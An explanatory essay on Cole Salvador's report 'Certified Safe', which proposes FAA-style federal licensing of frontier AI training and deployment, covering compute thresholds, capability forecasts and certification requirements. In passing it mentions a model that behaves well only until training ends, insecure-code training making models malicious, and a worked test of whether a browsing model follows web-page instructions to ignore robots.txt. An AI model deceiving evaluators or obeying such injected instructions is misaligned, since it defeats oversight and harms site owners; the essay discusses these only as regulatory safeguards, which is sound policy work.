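# Cole Salvador's "Certified Safe": a staged approval scheme for frontier AI

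## The report and the aircraft certification process it copies

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes licensing the most capable AI models in the United States. A company would need a federal agency's permission before it starts building a very large model, and again before it puts the model to use. Salvador published the report in August 2024, while an undergraduate at Harvard College, as his project for a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory, which paid for the work. At the time, any US company could legally train a model of any size. The one federal measure aimed at the largest models, a reporting requirement in an executive order, did not apply to any model that existed then.

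Others had proposed licensing AI before Salvador's report. In 2023 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, both told the Senate that they favoured licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their framework for an AI law. Other researchers had asked what AI policy could learn from drug regulation, among them Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who were more sceptical. Salvador adds a detailed procedure, most of it adapted from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic has since proposed its own FAA-style testing regime.

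According to the America First Policy Institute's staff page *Cole Salvador*, Salvador has since completed his degree in computer science and become the institute's Senior Analyst for AI and Emerging Technology Policy. The institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues on its *AI and Emerging Technology* page for freeing American developers from "a burdensome regulatory regime". In March 2026, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood praised the administration for repealing Biden-era rules. They also wrote that only the federal government can and should assess AI systems comprehensively for capabilities that matter to national security, and they asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, a statutory basis. *Certified Safe* proposes both this kind of assessment and the power to refuse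 permission.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product, or in some industries even developing it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of tests. The company has the burden of proving that the product is safe, whereas under ordinary liability law a product can be sold until someone shows that it did harm.

The FAA approves new aircraft designs through a process called type certification. The manufacturer discusses the design informally with the FAA, then files an application. For a sizable project, the FAA convenes a type certification board and decides how closely its own staff will follow the work.

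The two sides then agree on a list of requirements for this particular aircraft, called the certification basis. Most of the requirements come straight from the Code of Federal Regulations, and they are exact. For example, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet upward on the take-off path. After an emergency landing, the power supply for the emergency lights must keep them bright enough for at least ten minutes. Where a design has features that the code does not cover, the FAA adds "special conditions". The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft in the world, had 32 of them, including one for the stairways between its decks.

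Once it has the list of requirements, the manufacturer plans how to show that the aircraft meets each one. The FAA publishes guidance, known as Advisory Circulars, on how to do this for common requirements. Formal testing begins only after the planning. The manufacturer loads the structure, exposes the aircraft to extreme conditions and flies prototypes, then submits the data with an argument linking each result to the relevant requirement. FAA staff check the arguments and repeat a sample of the tests, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft to verify the flight data. If the aircraft meets every requirement, the manufacturer may produce and sell that design. The FAA continues to monitor it in service and can ground every aircraft of the type.

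Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same logic at a slower pace. The process grew out of a disaster in 1937, when an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing it for flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 added clinical trials of effectiveness. Today a company studies dosing and toxicity first, then runs trials on patients in phases. Each phase needs FDA clearance, which can take 30 days, and can last from a few months to four years. The company normally applies for approval after three of the four phases, and a review team then has six to ten months to decide.

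AI developers train a model in several months, so years of sequential trials would be hard to impose on them. Salvador therefore bases his scheme's structure on aircraft certification, in which manufacturers and the FAA plan the tests while the prototypes are still being built.

### What the aviation record measures

Much of the case for copying the FAA rests on its safety record. Salvador writes that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. He took the number of deaths from accident tables that end in 2022, and it is correct only for passengers on scheduled flights by US airlines. One died in 2018 after a fan blade broke in the engine of a Southwest Airlines jet, and the other in 2019 when a PenAir turboprop ran off a runway in Alaska. Cargo crashes in Alabama in 2013 and Texas in 2019 killed five more people aboard US commercial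 aircraft.

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter. Sixty of the dead were passengers, so this one accident raised Salvador's count of passenger deaths from two to 62.

The collision has little bearing on type certification, however. Neither aircraft had a mechanical failure. The helicopter was using a route that ran beneath the approach to the jet's runway, and the National Transportation Safety Board calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. This one was flying higher. Type certification doesn't cover route design, traffic control or military flying. The closest thing to a design question is the jet's collision-avoidance system, which deliberately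 doesn't instruct pilots to climb or descend so near the ground.

But if a collision of this kind does not count against type certification, the low death toll in the years before it cannot count wholly in its favour, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also helped keep it low. Accidents in which the aircraft itself failed, such as the broken fan blade of 2018, are better evidence. In November 2025 an engine and its mounting tore away from a UPS cargo jet taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The jet crashed, killing the three crew and more than ten people on the ground, and investigators found fatigue cracks in the mounting. The worst recent case, the Boeing 737 MAX, is missing from Salvador's figure because both of its fatal crashes happened to foreign airlines. The record is compatible with type certification working well, but it is weaker evidence of that than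 the figure of two deaths suggests.

### Why the method might suit AI

The models discussed here are programs that respond to text with text. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its behaviour. Training sets the weights by running the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training that fits a broadly knowledgeable model to a particular use, such as answering questions helpfully. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of FLOPs measures how much computation went into training.

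Salvador gives five reasons for thinking that approval regulation fits the largest models. The one that shapes his whole design is that developers already work in standard phases. They design a model, spend a few months and a great deal of money producing it, test it, release it and watch how it behaves. Aircraft manufacturers work in much the same way, so a regulator could place its checks at the existing transitions between phases. The similarity is weakest after release, because developers keep fine-tuning models that are already in use, and new behaviour can surface when millions of people try things that the testers did not.

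He also argues that approval suits industries with very low tolerance for risk, because the regulator decides for each product whether it may be sold and under what conditions. This is persuasive for the catastrophes he has most in mind, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over a powerful system. It is less persuasive for biased output and phishing scams, which he also lists as harms of AI, because society tolerates a good deal of both from other products.

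The number of cases should also be small, because only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would enter the process and few companies can afford training on that scale. A small agency could therefore examine each application closely. Salvador concedes that the caseload might become unmanageable if better algorithms bring many more companies and models into the process.

Certification also addresses the gap between what companies know about their models and what the government knows. A developer that needs approval has a reason to disclose safety information and to find better ways of producing it. In return, the agency has to protect trade secrets, as the FAA does through exemptions from freedom-of-information law.

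The last of the five reasons is recall. Since dangerous behaviour may appear only after release, Salvador wants a regulator that can order a model out of use, as the FAA did in early 2024 when it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspections were complete. Drug companies almost always recall dangerous products voluntarily, because the damage to their reputation and finances would be extreme, but he doubts that AI developers would be as cautious. He also claims that any regulator able to force recalls already controls, in effect, what reaches the market. This claim is too strong, because the US road safety agency can order recalls even though carmakers certify their own cars and need no approval before selling them. The risk of dangers appearing after release therefore supports recall powers much more strongly than it supports approval in advance.

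### Theft before release

Salvador's main argument for requiring permission before training, when there is not yet a model to test, is that a trained model could be stolen. Its weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it took to train. This could happen before release, so a check just before release may come too late. Salvador relies on a 2024 RAND study, in which researchers found the security of AI companies insufficient and doubted that even large investments would keep out the best-resourced states.

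Permission to begin training would help prevent theft through its conditions, since the agency would grant it only for data centres secure enough for the model that the company expects to produce. Salvador accepts that a first law might require approval only before release, with the earlier permission added once models become more obvious targets.

There is more evidence of theft now than in 2024, but it does not all support the same remedy. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, describes the case of Linwei Ding, whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google. Ding boasted of knowing Google's computing platform, which is valuable but distinct from model weights. People inside AI companies reportedly believe that foreign states steal weights regularly, which is worrying but hearsay. The best-documented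 form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese developers. Distillation requires only access to a model that answers questions, so guarding a data centre does not prevent it.

Mahmood also gives a counterexample to the claim in *Certified Safe* that costly aircraft designs "are not regularly stolen". From about 2013 to 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, ran a campaign to steal engine designs and other secrets from American and French aviation companies, and a US jury convicted him in 2021. Xu targeted the companies, so the case is not evidence that the FAA leaks, but it shows that a regulator can keep its own files safe while the industry it oversees loses the same secrets.

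### The agency and its five phases

To make the scheme concrete, Salvador invents a regulator, the Federal AI Administration (FAIA), and places it in the Department of Energy. He says it could also be part of the Department of Commerce, and he thinks the procedure would work equally well under a new or existing body. The FAIA would regulate the model itself, while other rules would cover the products that other companies build on it. It would also certify the data centres involved, an idea Salvador takes from the FAA's separate process for approving aircraft factories.

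The company seeking permission is called the applicant. The FAIA would set up a Board for nearly every project, based on the FAA's type certification boards, though a small change to an existing model might not need one. The Board's members would be the senior FAIA inspectors and officials assigned to the project, independent experts in machine learning, and any consultants the Board asks for. The Board would first decide how involved to be, and would look harder at an inexperienced applicant or an unusual design. It would then rule on the applicant's documents at every gate, a point the project may not pass until the regulator has accepted a document or an action.

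Salvador divides the process into five phases. The last phase has no closing document because its duties continue as long as the model is in use.

| Phase | Document that closes it | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Compute report | Applicant |
| Before Training | Training Authorization, in response to a Training Authorization Application | FAIA writes the authorization; applicant writes the application |
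| Training | Certification Basis and Project-Specific Certification Plan | Mainly the FAIA for the basis; mainly the applicant for the plan |
| Compliance Showing and Finding | Model deployment card and instructions for continued safety | FAIA |
| Post-Deployment | None | No one |

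## Permission to train

### The compute report

AI companies release a new generation of models every one to two years and start work on the next soon after each release. During Ideation, the first phase of Salvador's process, the company is still choosing a design and talks to the FAIA informally. They discuss which features and abilities the company could later show to be safe, so that both sides can begin developing tests for anything unusual. They also start negotiating a timetable around the company's preferred release date.

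The phase ends with the compute report, in which the applicant states how much computation it plans to use for training. The total covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large share of the useful text on the internet. Only projects above 10^26 FLOP normally have to go further. Salvador took the figure from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He prefers computation to other measures because it correlates strongly with risk, a company can estimate it before training, and an inspector can verify it. The same order required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would need about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10^26.

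When Salvador wrote *Certified Safe*, no known model had passed the threshold. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used on the order of 10^25 FLOP. Training computation was growing more than fourfold a year, fast enough to close a tenfold gap in about 20 months, so the largest runs should have passed the threshold during 2025. Most developers do not publish their figures, so any count of models above the threshold depends on outside estimates. The compute report would give the agency the actual figures.

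Salvador wants the FAIA to apply the threshold flexibly. It could include a project slightly below 10^26 FLOP, since the company's plans are not yet final, or a smaller project with a novel design, such as an architecture that gets more ability out of the same computation. The exception for novel designs matters because a count of operations doesn't measure improvements in method. One of Salvador's examples is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This technique improved every sufficiently capable model at once, with no further training. But the FAIA can only apply the exception if it hears about projects below the threshold, and Salvador doesn't say how small a project must be for its developer to skip the report.

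### The application

A company above the threshold next applies for a Training Authorization. It should have a final design by now, and the first of the application's five parts describes the design's architecture, training data and anything else that affects performance. The applicant marks whatever it considers a trade secret. It also says where it plans to deploy the model, for example on a public website or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

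The second part is a timetable that gives the precise amount of computation and the order of the training stages. After pretraining, the stages usually include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Salvador expects no difficulty with the timetable, because developers already work out the best use of their computation before they start.

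The next part of the application is the checkpoint capability estimates. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which the developer can test much like a finished model. The applicant forecasts the model's performance, for instance on standard tests, at a series of checkpoints. It gives a tolerance range for each forecast, along with the supporting data and reasoning. Salvador expects the FAIA to examine this part most closely and to reject most applications whose forecasts it cannot verify as reasonable. A very novel model may have wide ranges, which the applicant then adjusts as training proceeds.

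The forecasts determine the fourth part, the safety measures during training. The more capable the model is likely to become, the more the developer must do to catch dangerous behaviour early and to guard against a model that behaves well only until training ends. Salvador suggests testing in layers, with quick tests very often, longer ones less often and the full set at regular intervals. The measures must be in place before training begins and include a buffer, so that they still work if the model turns out somewhat more capable than forecast. Salvador takes the idea of a buffer from AI companies' published safety policies.

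The last part covers the data centres. The FAIA could certify a site for a single project, or certify it in advance up to a security level defined by the strength of the attackers it can keep out. Similar requirements apply to every other place that holds the model, to staff credentials and to the code for using the model. This part may be the hardest to satisfy. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no company then met even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If the FAIA had required protection against foreign states in 2024, it could not have authorised any company.

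The Board then decides how to verify each part. Like the FAA and FDA, it may inspect sites and demand any information relevant to the application. Salvador sets no deadline for its decision. Once the Board has verified the forecasts and safeguards, the FAIA issues the Training Authorization, which fixes the design, the timetable, the computation for each stage and the data centres the company may use. The company notifies the agency and starts training. If it misses its deadlines, it may have to wait longer for final certification.

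### Checking forecasts during training

During the several months of training, some FAIA staff draft the deployment requirements with the applicant while others monitor the run. The monitors inspect the sites and confirm that the scale and data match the authorization. Their main task is to compare the forecasts with the results, a step Salvador adds to the aviation process.

At each checkpoint the applicant tests the model, using fine-tuning or similar methods to bring out its full ability. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the applicant must revise its later forecasts. It doesn't have to explain the unexpected score, because developers often can't. It can restore confidence by getting the next forecasts right, or by showing that the unexpected ability is no cause for concern. If the revised forecasts point to a much more capable model, the applicant must strengthen its safety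 and security. The Board can also halt training, for instance when a model only a third of the way through training already matches the best in the world and is likely to improve substantially, or when the Board would probably have refused the application had it seen the new forecasts at the start.

In an example with invented numbers, a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and forecasts its model's score, out of 100, on a test of breaking into computer networks. The Board approves safeguards adequate for a model that scores up to 65, five points above the top of the final forecast range.

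| Share of training completed | Original forecast (range) | Measured score | Forecast revised at halfway (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 (15–25) | 22 | |
| 50% | 35 (29–41) | 48 | |
| 75% | 45 (38–52) | | 62 (55–69) |
| 100% | 52 (44–60) | | 72 (64–80) |

At halfway the model scores 48, seven points above its range. The company now expects a final score of 72, which is more than its safeguards can handle, and the revised range already reaches 69 at the three-quarter mark. It therefore has to strengthen its data centre, or move to a better-protected one, before then. Suppose it does, and the new safeguards are good for a score of 85. If the model scores 63 at the next checkpoint, it is within the new range and training continues. If it scores 78 instead, the second forecast will also have failed, with a quarter of the training left and only seven points of protection remaining, and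 the Board would have good reason to order a pause.

Because it under-predicted, this company needs an emergency upgrade and perhaps has to leave its chips idle for weeks. If it had forecast 90, it would have paid from the start for protection that the model did not need. Salvador relies on these two costs to make applicants forecast accurately. A company could avoid both by giving a range so wide that hardly any result falls outside it. The FAIA could discourage this by setting safeguards for the top of the range, as in the example, so that a wider range costs more, but Salvador does not specify which point in the range should determine the safeguards.

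A pause also comes too late to prevent theft, because by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, a model with that ability already exists and a thief could copy its weights. Until the company improves its security, only the buffer protects those weights.

### How well developers can forecast

The forecasts depend largely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For a given training method, loss L falls as computation C grows, roughly as L = E + a/C^b. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that a developer can estimate from small runs. Because b is small, each further improvement takes many times more computation.

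Predicting the loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Researchers have methods for predicting test scores from loss, but Salvador concedes that these may miss emergent capabilities, which appear abruptly as models grow. Some researchers suspect that the jumps are an artefact of how people measure performance. Salvador replies that the problem is real in practice because developers test only at intervals and with imperfect tests.

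The constants also hold only for the training method that produced them. A developer that adopts a better method can repeat its small runs to estimate new constants, but the FAIA often could not check the resulting forecast against the public record because, as Salvador notes, progress comes mainly from companies' own unpublished research. The agency would have to judge the forecast on experiments that only the applicant had performed, so the duty to hand over the underlying data is essential to the scheme.

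The check would still be useful if forecasts were inaccurate, because a failed forecast is a sign that the developer doesn't understand the run. But if most runs fall outside their forecast ranges, the Board must either pause training often or accept ranges too wide to give any warning. The check therefore works best when surprises are rare, although Salvador counts unpredictable jumps in ability among the main risks of AI.

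### The decay of the threshold

Salvador grades the decay of the compute threshold as a deep challenge, meaning it needs much further work before the scheme can succeed. He cites better methods, which halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and better chips, which double the computation a dollar buys about every two years. Over one year, the first trend divides the cost of a given capability by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, and the second divides it by 2^(12/24), or about 1.4. Together they cut the cost to a quarter each year. A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would therefore cost $150 million divided by 4^4, or about $0.6 million, in 2028. Salvador's figures, from a study by Paul Scharre, are $1 million in 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

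Salvador concludes that with an unchanged threshold the FAIA would end up regulating anyone with a few AI chips, which cost about $30,000 each. This confuses the cost of training a model to a given capability with the cost of a given amount of computation. The $0.6 million pays for a model as capable as the 10^26-FLOP model of 2024, but after six halvings that model needs only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, one sixty-fourth of the threshold. The cost of a 10^26-FLOP run falls only as chips improve, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and would still be more than $37 million in 2028. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the Nvidia H100 he uses as his example, would take more than 3,000 years to complete the run.

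So the main problem with a fixed threshold is that it lets capable models through. The caseload would still grow, because spending on the largest runs was doubling every nine months when Salvador wrote, but the new applicants would be companies with tens of millions of dollars to spend. His fear about small actors would come true only if the FAIA kept lowering the threshold to follow capability, in which case by 2028 the threshold would have to cover runs that cost about as much as 20 chips.

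How much this matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against, the agency can stop restricting older ones and raise the threshold as the largest models grow. Belfield expects the threshold to rise this way, so that it covers only a few systems. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, it is just as harmful in a model that costs $0.6 million to train, which far more people can afford.

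In *Certified Safe* Salvador suggests tiers that range from a duty to report to full certification and take a company's record into account. He would also let the FAIA raise or lower the threshold as it gains experience. Tiers fit the problem better, because the agency could track small but capable models without convening a Board for each. But the lowest tier might eventually include universities and small companies, and a duty to report would not stop any of them from training a dangerous model.

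### Other proposals for a training gate

A month after Salvador, Belfield proposed introducing a similar approval requirement gradually. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do. It would include evidence on expected abilities, security and plans for testing. Its content resembles that of Salvador's application, but the government could not yet refuse permission. Approval might later become mandatory, as it already is for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. To secure compliance, governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

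The gradual path would give officials practice in judging forecasts before a company's permission depended on them. But companies would not need permission to train in the early years, which is a serious drawback if capabilities are advancing quickly. Belfield also concedes that the case for the whole plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, and the same weakness undermines Salvador's threshold.

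Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying it, and would stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

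*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system. The head of the new department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could adjust the definition as the technology changed. Companies would have to open their data centres and other infrastructure to the department, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

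Salvador's scheme lets a company train once it meets the conditions, whereas the bill first stops all advanced development, and some models could never receive permission. The bill defines superintelligence by ability, which a developer can measure only once a model is at least partly trained. To enforce the ban before then, the department would need forecasts much like Salvador's.

The bill, H.R. 10538, had not passed by mid-November 2026, and at that time Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the incoming Democratic majority.

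### The constitutional question

A company could challenge any of these gates in court. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites Salvador's work as showing how FAA certification could apply to AI. It argues that approval regulation can survive a court challenge if Congress drafts it carefully.

Much depends on whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers making a model. The closest case dates from the 1990s and concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that its author, Bernstein, could not publish without a government licence. The courts protected the program's source code, which programmers read to exchange ideas, but the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken a model's weights to object code because people don't discuss the trillions of individual numbers. They think training algorithms, which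 engineers write, read and teach, are probably protected speech. The Bernstein ruling isn't binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing scheme is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Courts can accept such schemes if they include clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Salvador's training gate falls short on several of these. He does not state which forecast abilities would be too dangerous to permit, he gives the Board no deadline, and approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. Congress could add a time limit and written criteria. It could also require the FAIA to justify refusals in court, even if the company had to prove its case to the agency first.

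Critics can object that safety rules for a language model are rules about what it may say. The tests consist largely of text, and training a model to pass them can alter its answers on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher acknowledge that such side effects are real and poorly understood. In one experiment, training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious in other contexts. They answer that the government's purpose would be to prevent conduct, such as building a biological weapon. They contrast this purpose with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

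Mark and Scher accept that a court might still find the rules target the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the rules are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They believe the government could, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either planned an imminent attack.

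Most of this analysis concerns the release of models, and refusing permission to train one raises somewhat different issues. The Board would be judging a forecast of the model's abilities before any text exists, which weakens the charge of censorship. But it would also be preventing the model from existing at all, because of a prediction that might be wrong.

Whatever the courts decide about speech, the FAIA would need a new act of Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress to regulate questions of major economic or political importance, and no agency has it for AI capabilities in general. Biden's order, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. An existing department could therefore run the scheme, as Salvador suggests, only if Congress gave it new powers.

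Mark and Scher consider the slow pace of rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation. A significant rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in a second review. Together these steps can take about eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. By Salvador's figures, the computation needed for a given capability halves in that time, so a new threshold could be out of date by a factor of two on the day it took effect. Congress can exempt an agency from parts of this procedure, and Mark and Scher urge it to override the White House review. Congress could also write a schedule of yearly changes to the threshold into the act.

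## Permission to deploy

### Writing the requirements

A company with a Training Authorization may build its model but not release it. During training, the company and the FAIA write two documents that will govern the release decision. The FAIA leads the writing of the Certification Basis, a list of requirements specific to the model. The company leads on the Project-Specific Certification Plan, which sets out the tests, procedures and schedule for showing that the model meets those requirements. Salvador adopts the FAA's standard for a good plan, which is that officials should be able to tell from it that passing the tests would show compliance with the whole Certification Basis.

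As in aviation, most requirements would come from a standing federal code. The code would cover harms to society, such as bias and misinformation, and catastrophic harms, such as military misuse. It would also sort models by their planned use, much as the FAA has separate rules for airliners and helicopters. A model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than one open to the public. *Certified Safe* offers three tests for a good list of requirements but doesn't propose the list, which Salvador says would probably be longer than his report.

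Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a reliable test for it exists or soon will. The test should rarely fail a model that meets the requirement or pass one that doesn't. Requirements should also be specific. For example, the FAA sets a minimum climb gradient of 1.2 percent, so measuring an aircraft's climb largely settles whether it complies. Salvador's nearest equivalent for AI is a maximum rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a standard set of questions that tests for social bias.

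The list of requirements should be comprehensive enough that a model meeting all of them is ready for release. Salvador would achieve this mainly through threat modelling, in which officials identify the ways a system could cause harm and write requirements to match. He would also invite public comment. Comments on the 2022 chip export controls identified several loopholes, and the government drew on those comments when it updated the rules a year later.

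It is hard to satisfy all three tests at once. A list of exact benchmark scores is easy to check, but it can omit something important while giving "an illusion of safety assurance". Salvador suggests that early versions of the basis rely more on broad principles, which regulators can turn into exact rules as they gain experience. The first applicants would therefore be the least certain about what they had to prove.

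The FAIA would add special conditions for features that the code does not cover, as the FAA did for the A380. If tests during training suggest that a model will be able to browse the web by itself, for example, the FAIA could require it to reliably obey robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated programs may visit. The company would then have to design new experiments to show that the model does so.

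### Training before the list is final

The Certification Basis is due at the end of training, together with the certification plan and the finished model. Salvador would like all three to be ready at about the same time, but expects the documents to take somewhat longer because late test results may affect them. The company therefore pays for training before it knows exactly what the model must do to be released. Aircraft manufacturers have less of this problem because a feature such as a stairway between decks is visible in the drawings, while an unexpected ability in a model may appear only after much of the training is done.

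Two parts of the scheme reduce the risk. The informal talks during Ideation give the company a chance to drop a feature that nobody knows how to test. The standing code would settle the common requirements in advance, and the FAIA would publish guidance on accepted tests, as the FAA does in its Advisory Circulars. But neither measure helps with a requirement that arises from the training run, and the first applicants may have little code or guidance to consult.

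The FAIA could go further by fixing the basis when training starts and reopening it only if the model's abilities differ from the forecast. A company that forecast well would then know its requirements before spending the money on training. This would also help the agency, because officials who have authorized a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars may be reluctant to add a requirement that the finished model cannot meet.

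### Data, argument and verification

After training, the applicant generates data about the model and uses the data to argue that each requirement is met. The FAIA verifies both the data and the arguments. The applicant can submit each result as soon as it is ready, so the FAIA can begin checking while other tests continue.

The tests include benchmarks and red teaming, in which people attack the model to provoke bad behaviour. As at the training checkpoints, testers try to bring out the model's full ability, but Salvador limits them to methods that would be available in the planned deployment. For example, if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers should consider fine-tuning it too. This limit keeps the work manageable, but a thief who copied the weights could use other methods. The scheme relies more on security than on these tests to prevent harm from a stolen model.

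When a requirement is a maximum score on a benchmark, the argument that it has been met is short. A broader requirement needs a structured argument, for which Salvador suggests Goal Structuring Notation, a method engineers have used for aircraft, submarines and railways. The argument is a tree with the requirement as the goal at the top. A strategy divides that goal into subgoals, and evidence supports each subgoal.

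To verify the results, the FAIA needs full access to the trained model, so that it can repeat any experiment the developer could run. It would repeat a representative sample, and Salvador suggests keeping the selection secret from the applicant to guard against falsified results. The agency would also run its own tests, drawn from a private collection that grows with each project. Its staff would inspect sites and look for gaps in the arguments. Once the model has satisfied every requirement, the Board would meet again to consider the model's safety as a whole.

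### One requirement worked through

Suppose the FAIA's special condition on robots.txt requires that the model open a forbidden page in fewer than 1 in 10,000 browsing tasks (an invented figure). The applicant could divide this goal by the possible causes of a violation, and add a safeguard in case the model fails anyway.

| Subgoal | Applicant's evidence | FAIA's check |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys the file on ordinary tasks | No violations in 30,000 simulated tasks | Repeats a secret sample and adds tasks on its own test sites |
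| The model obeys the file even if a user asks it not to | Red teaming by people who try to persuade it | Has its own staff try |
| The model does not follow instructions on web pages to ignore the file | Tests on pages that contain such instructions | Writes instructions that the applicant has not seen |
| Separate software blocks forbidden requests that the model makes anyway | The filter stops 99 percent of forbidden requests | Inspects the code and sends requests of its own |

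The figure of 30,000 comes from a standard calculation. If the model breaks the rule in a proportion p of tasks, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, this chance is 5 percent when n is about 30,000. Finding no violations in that many tasks therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the true violation rate is lower than 1 in 10,000.

The filter is in line with Salvador's advice to use several layers of protection. If users could get the model to request a forbidden page once in 1,000 tasks, and the filter missed one such request in 100, a forbidden page would open once in 100,000 tasks. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and a robots.txt file with an unusual layout might cause both the model and the filter to fail. The Board would also have to judge how closely the simulated tasks resemble real ones,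 because running more of them does not help if they differ in some important way.

### Failure and the deployment card

If the Board cannot verify a requirement, it may ask for more experiments or a better argument. It may also conclude that the model cannot meet the requirement in its present form. The applicant can then ask to change either the model or the planned deployment. Changing the model is often expensive because fine-tuning can alter behaviour that the applicant has already tested, so the applicant must repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. Automated tests may cost little to rerun.

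Salvador thinks applicants may prefer to narrow the deployment, because the troublesome requirement may then no longer apply. The company in the example could release its model without web browsing. Narrowing works less well if the company withdraws the model from the public but keeps it for its own engineers. Salvador counts internal use among the most dangerous kinds of deployment, because outsiders can see little of it. Rules for internal models could be lenient on bias but would need to be strict on security and loss of control.

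Once the Board is satisfied, the FAIA issues a model deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may use the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also set procedures for emergency shutdown, outside monitoring, human oversight, and security at every site that stores or runs the model. It comes with instructions for continued safety, which the company must follow after release.

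### The difficulty of demonstrating safety

All of this assumes that someone can demonstrate that a model is safe, and Salvador identifies three challenges to doing so. He grades quantifying risk as "blurry", meaning that nobody can yet judge how serious that challenge is, and grades both specifying the basis and showing compliance as "deep".

A regulator that understands a risk can set a numerical limit on it. For commercial space launches, the FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast not exceed 0.0001. Nobody can reliably calculate a similar figure for most risks from AI. One proposal that Salvador cites would assign a probability to each claim in a structured argument, such as 99.7 percent for the claim that a model does not show racist behaviour in its decisions, and then combine the probabilities. Even if the individual probabilities were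 reliable, they would need to be very high in a long argument. If 100 independent claims are each 99.7 percent likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.997^100, or about 74 percent.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that AI is a poor fit for the conditions under which approval regulation works. Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed measurements and statistics for liver damage. Trials also make harms more likely to appear often enough for statistical analysis. In a passage that Salvador quotes, they call this a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". With AI, regulators may not know the probabilities of harm or even what the harms are. The product is also harder to define, because developers keep modifying their models, whereas a drug is an identifiable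 molecule.

Carpenter and Ezell object to applying approval regulation to AI simplistically, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. They expect better testing and experience with other AI rules to remove some of the obstacles.

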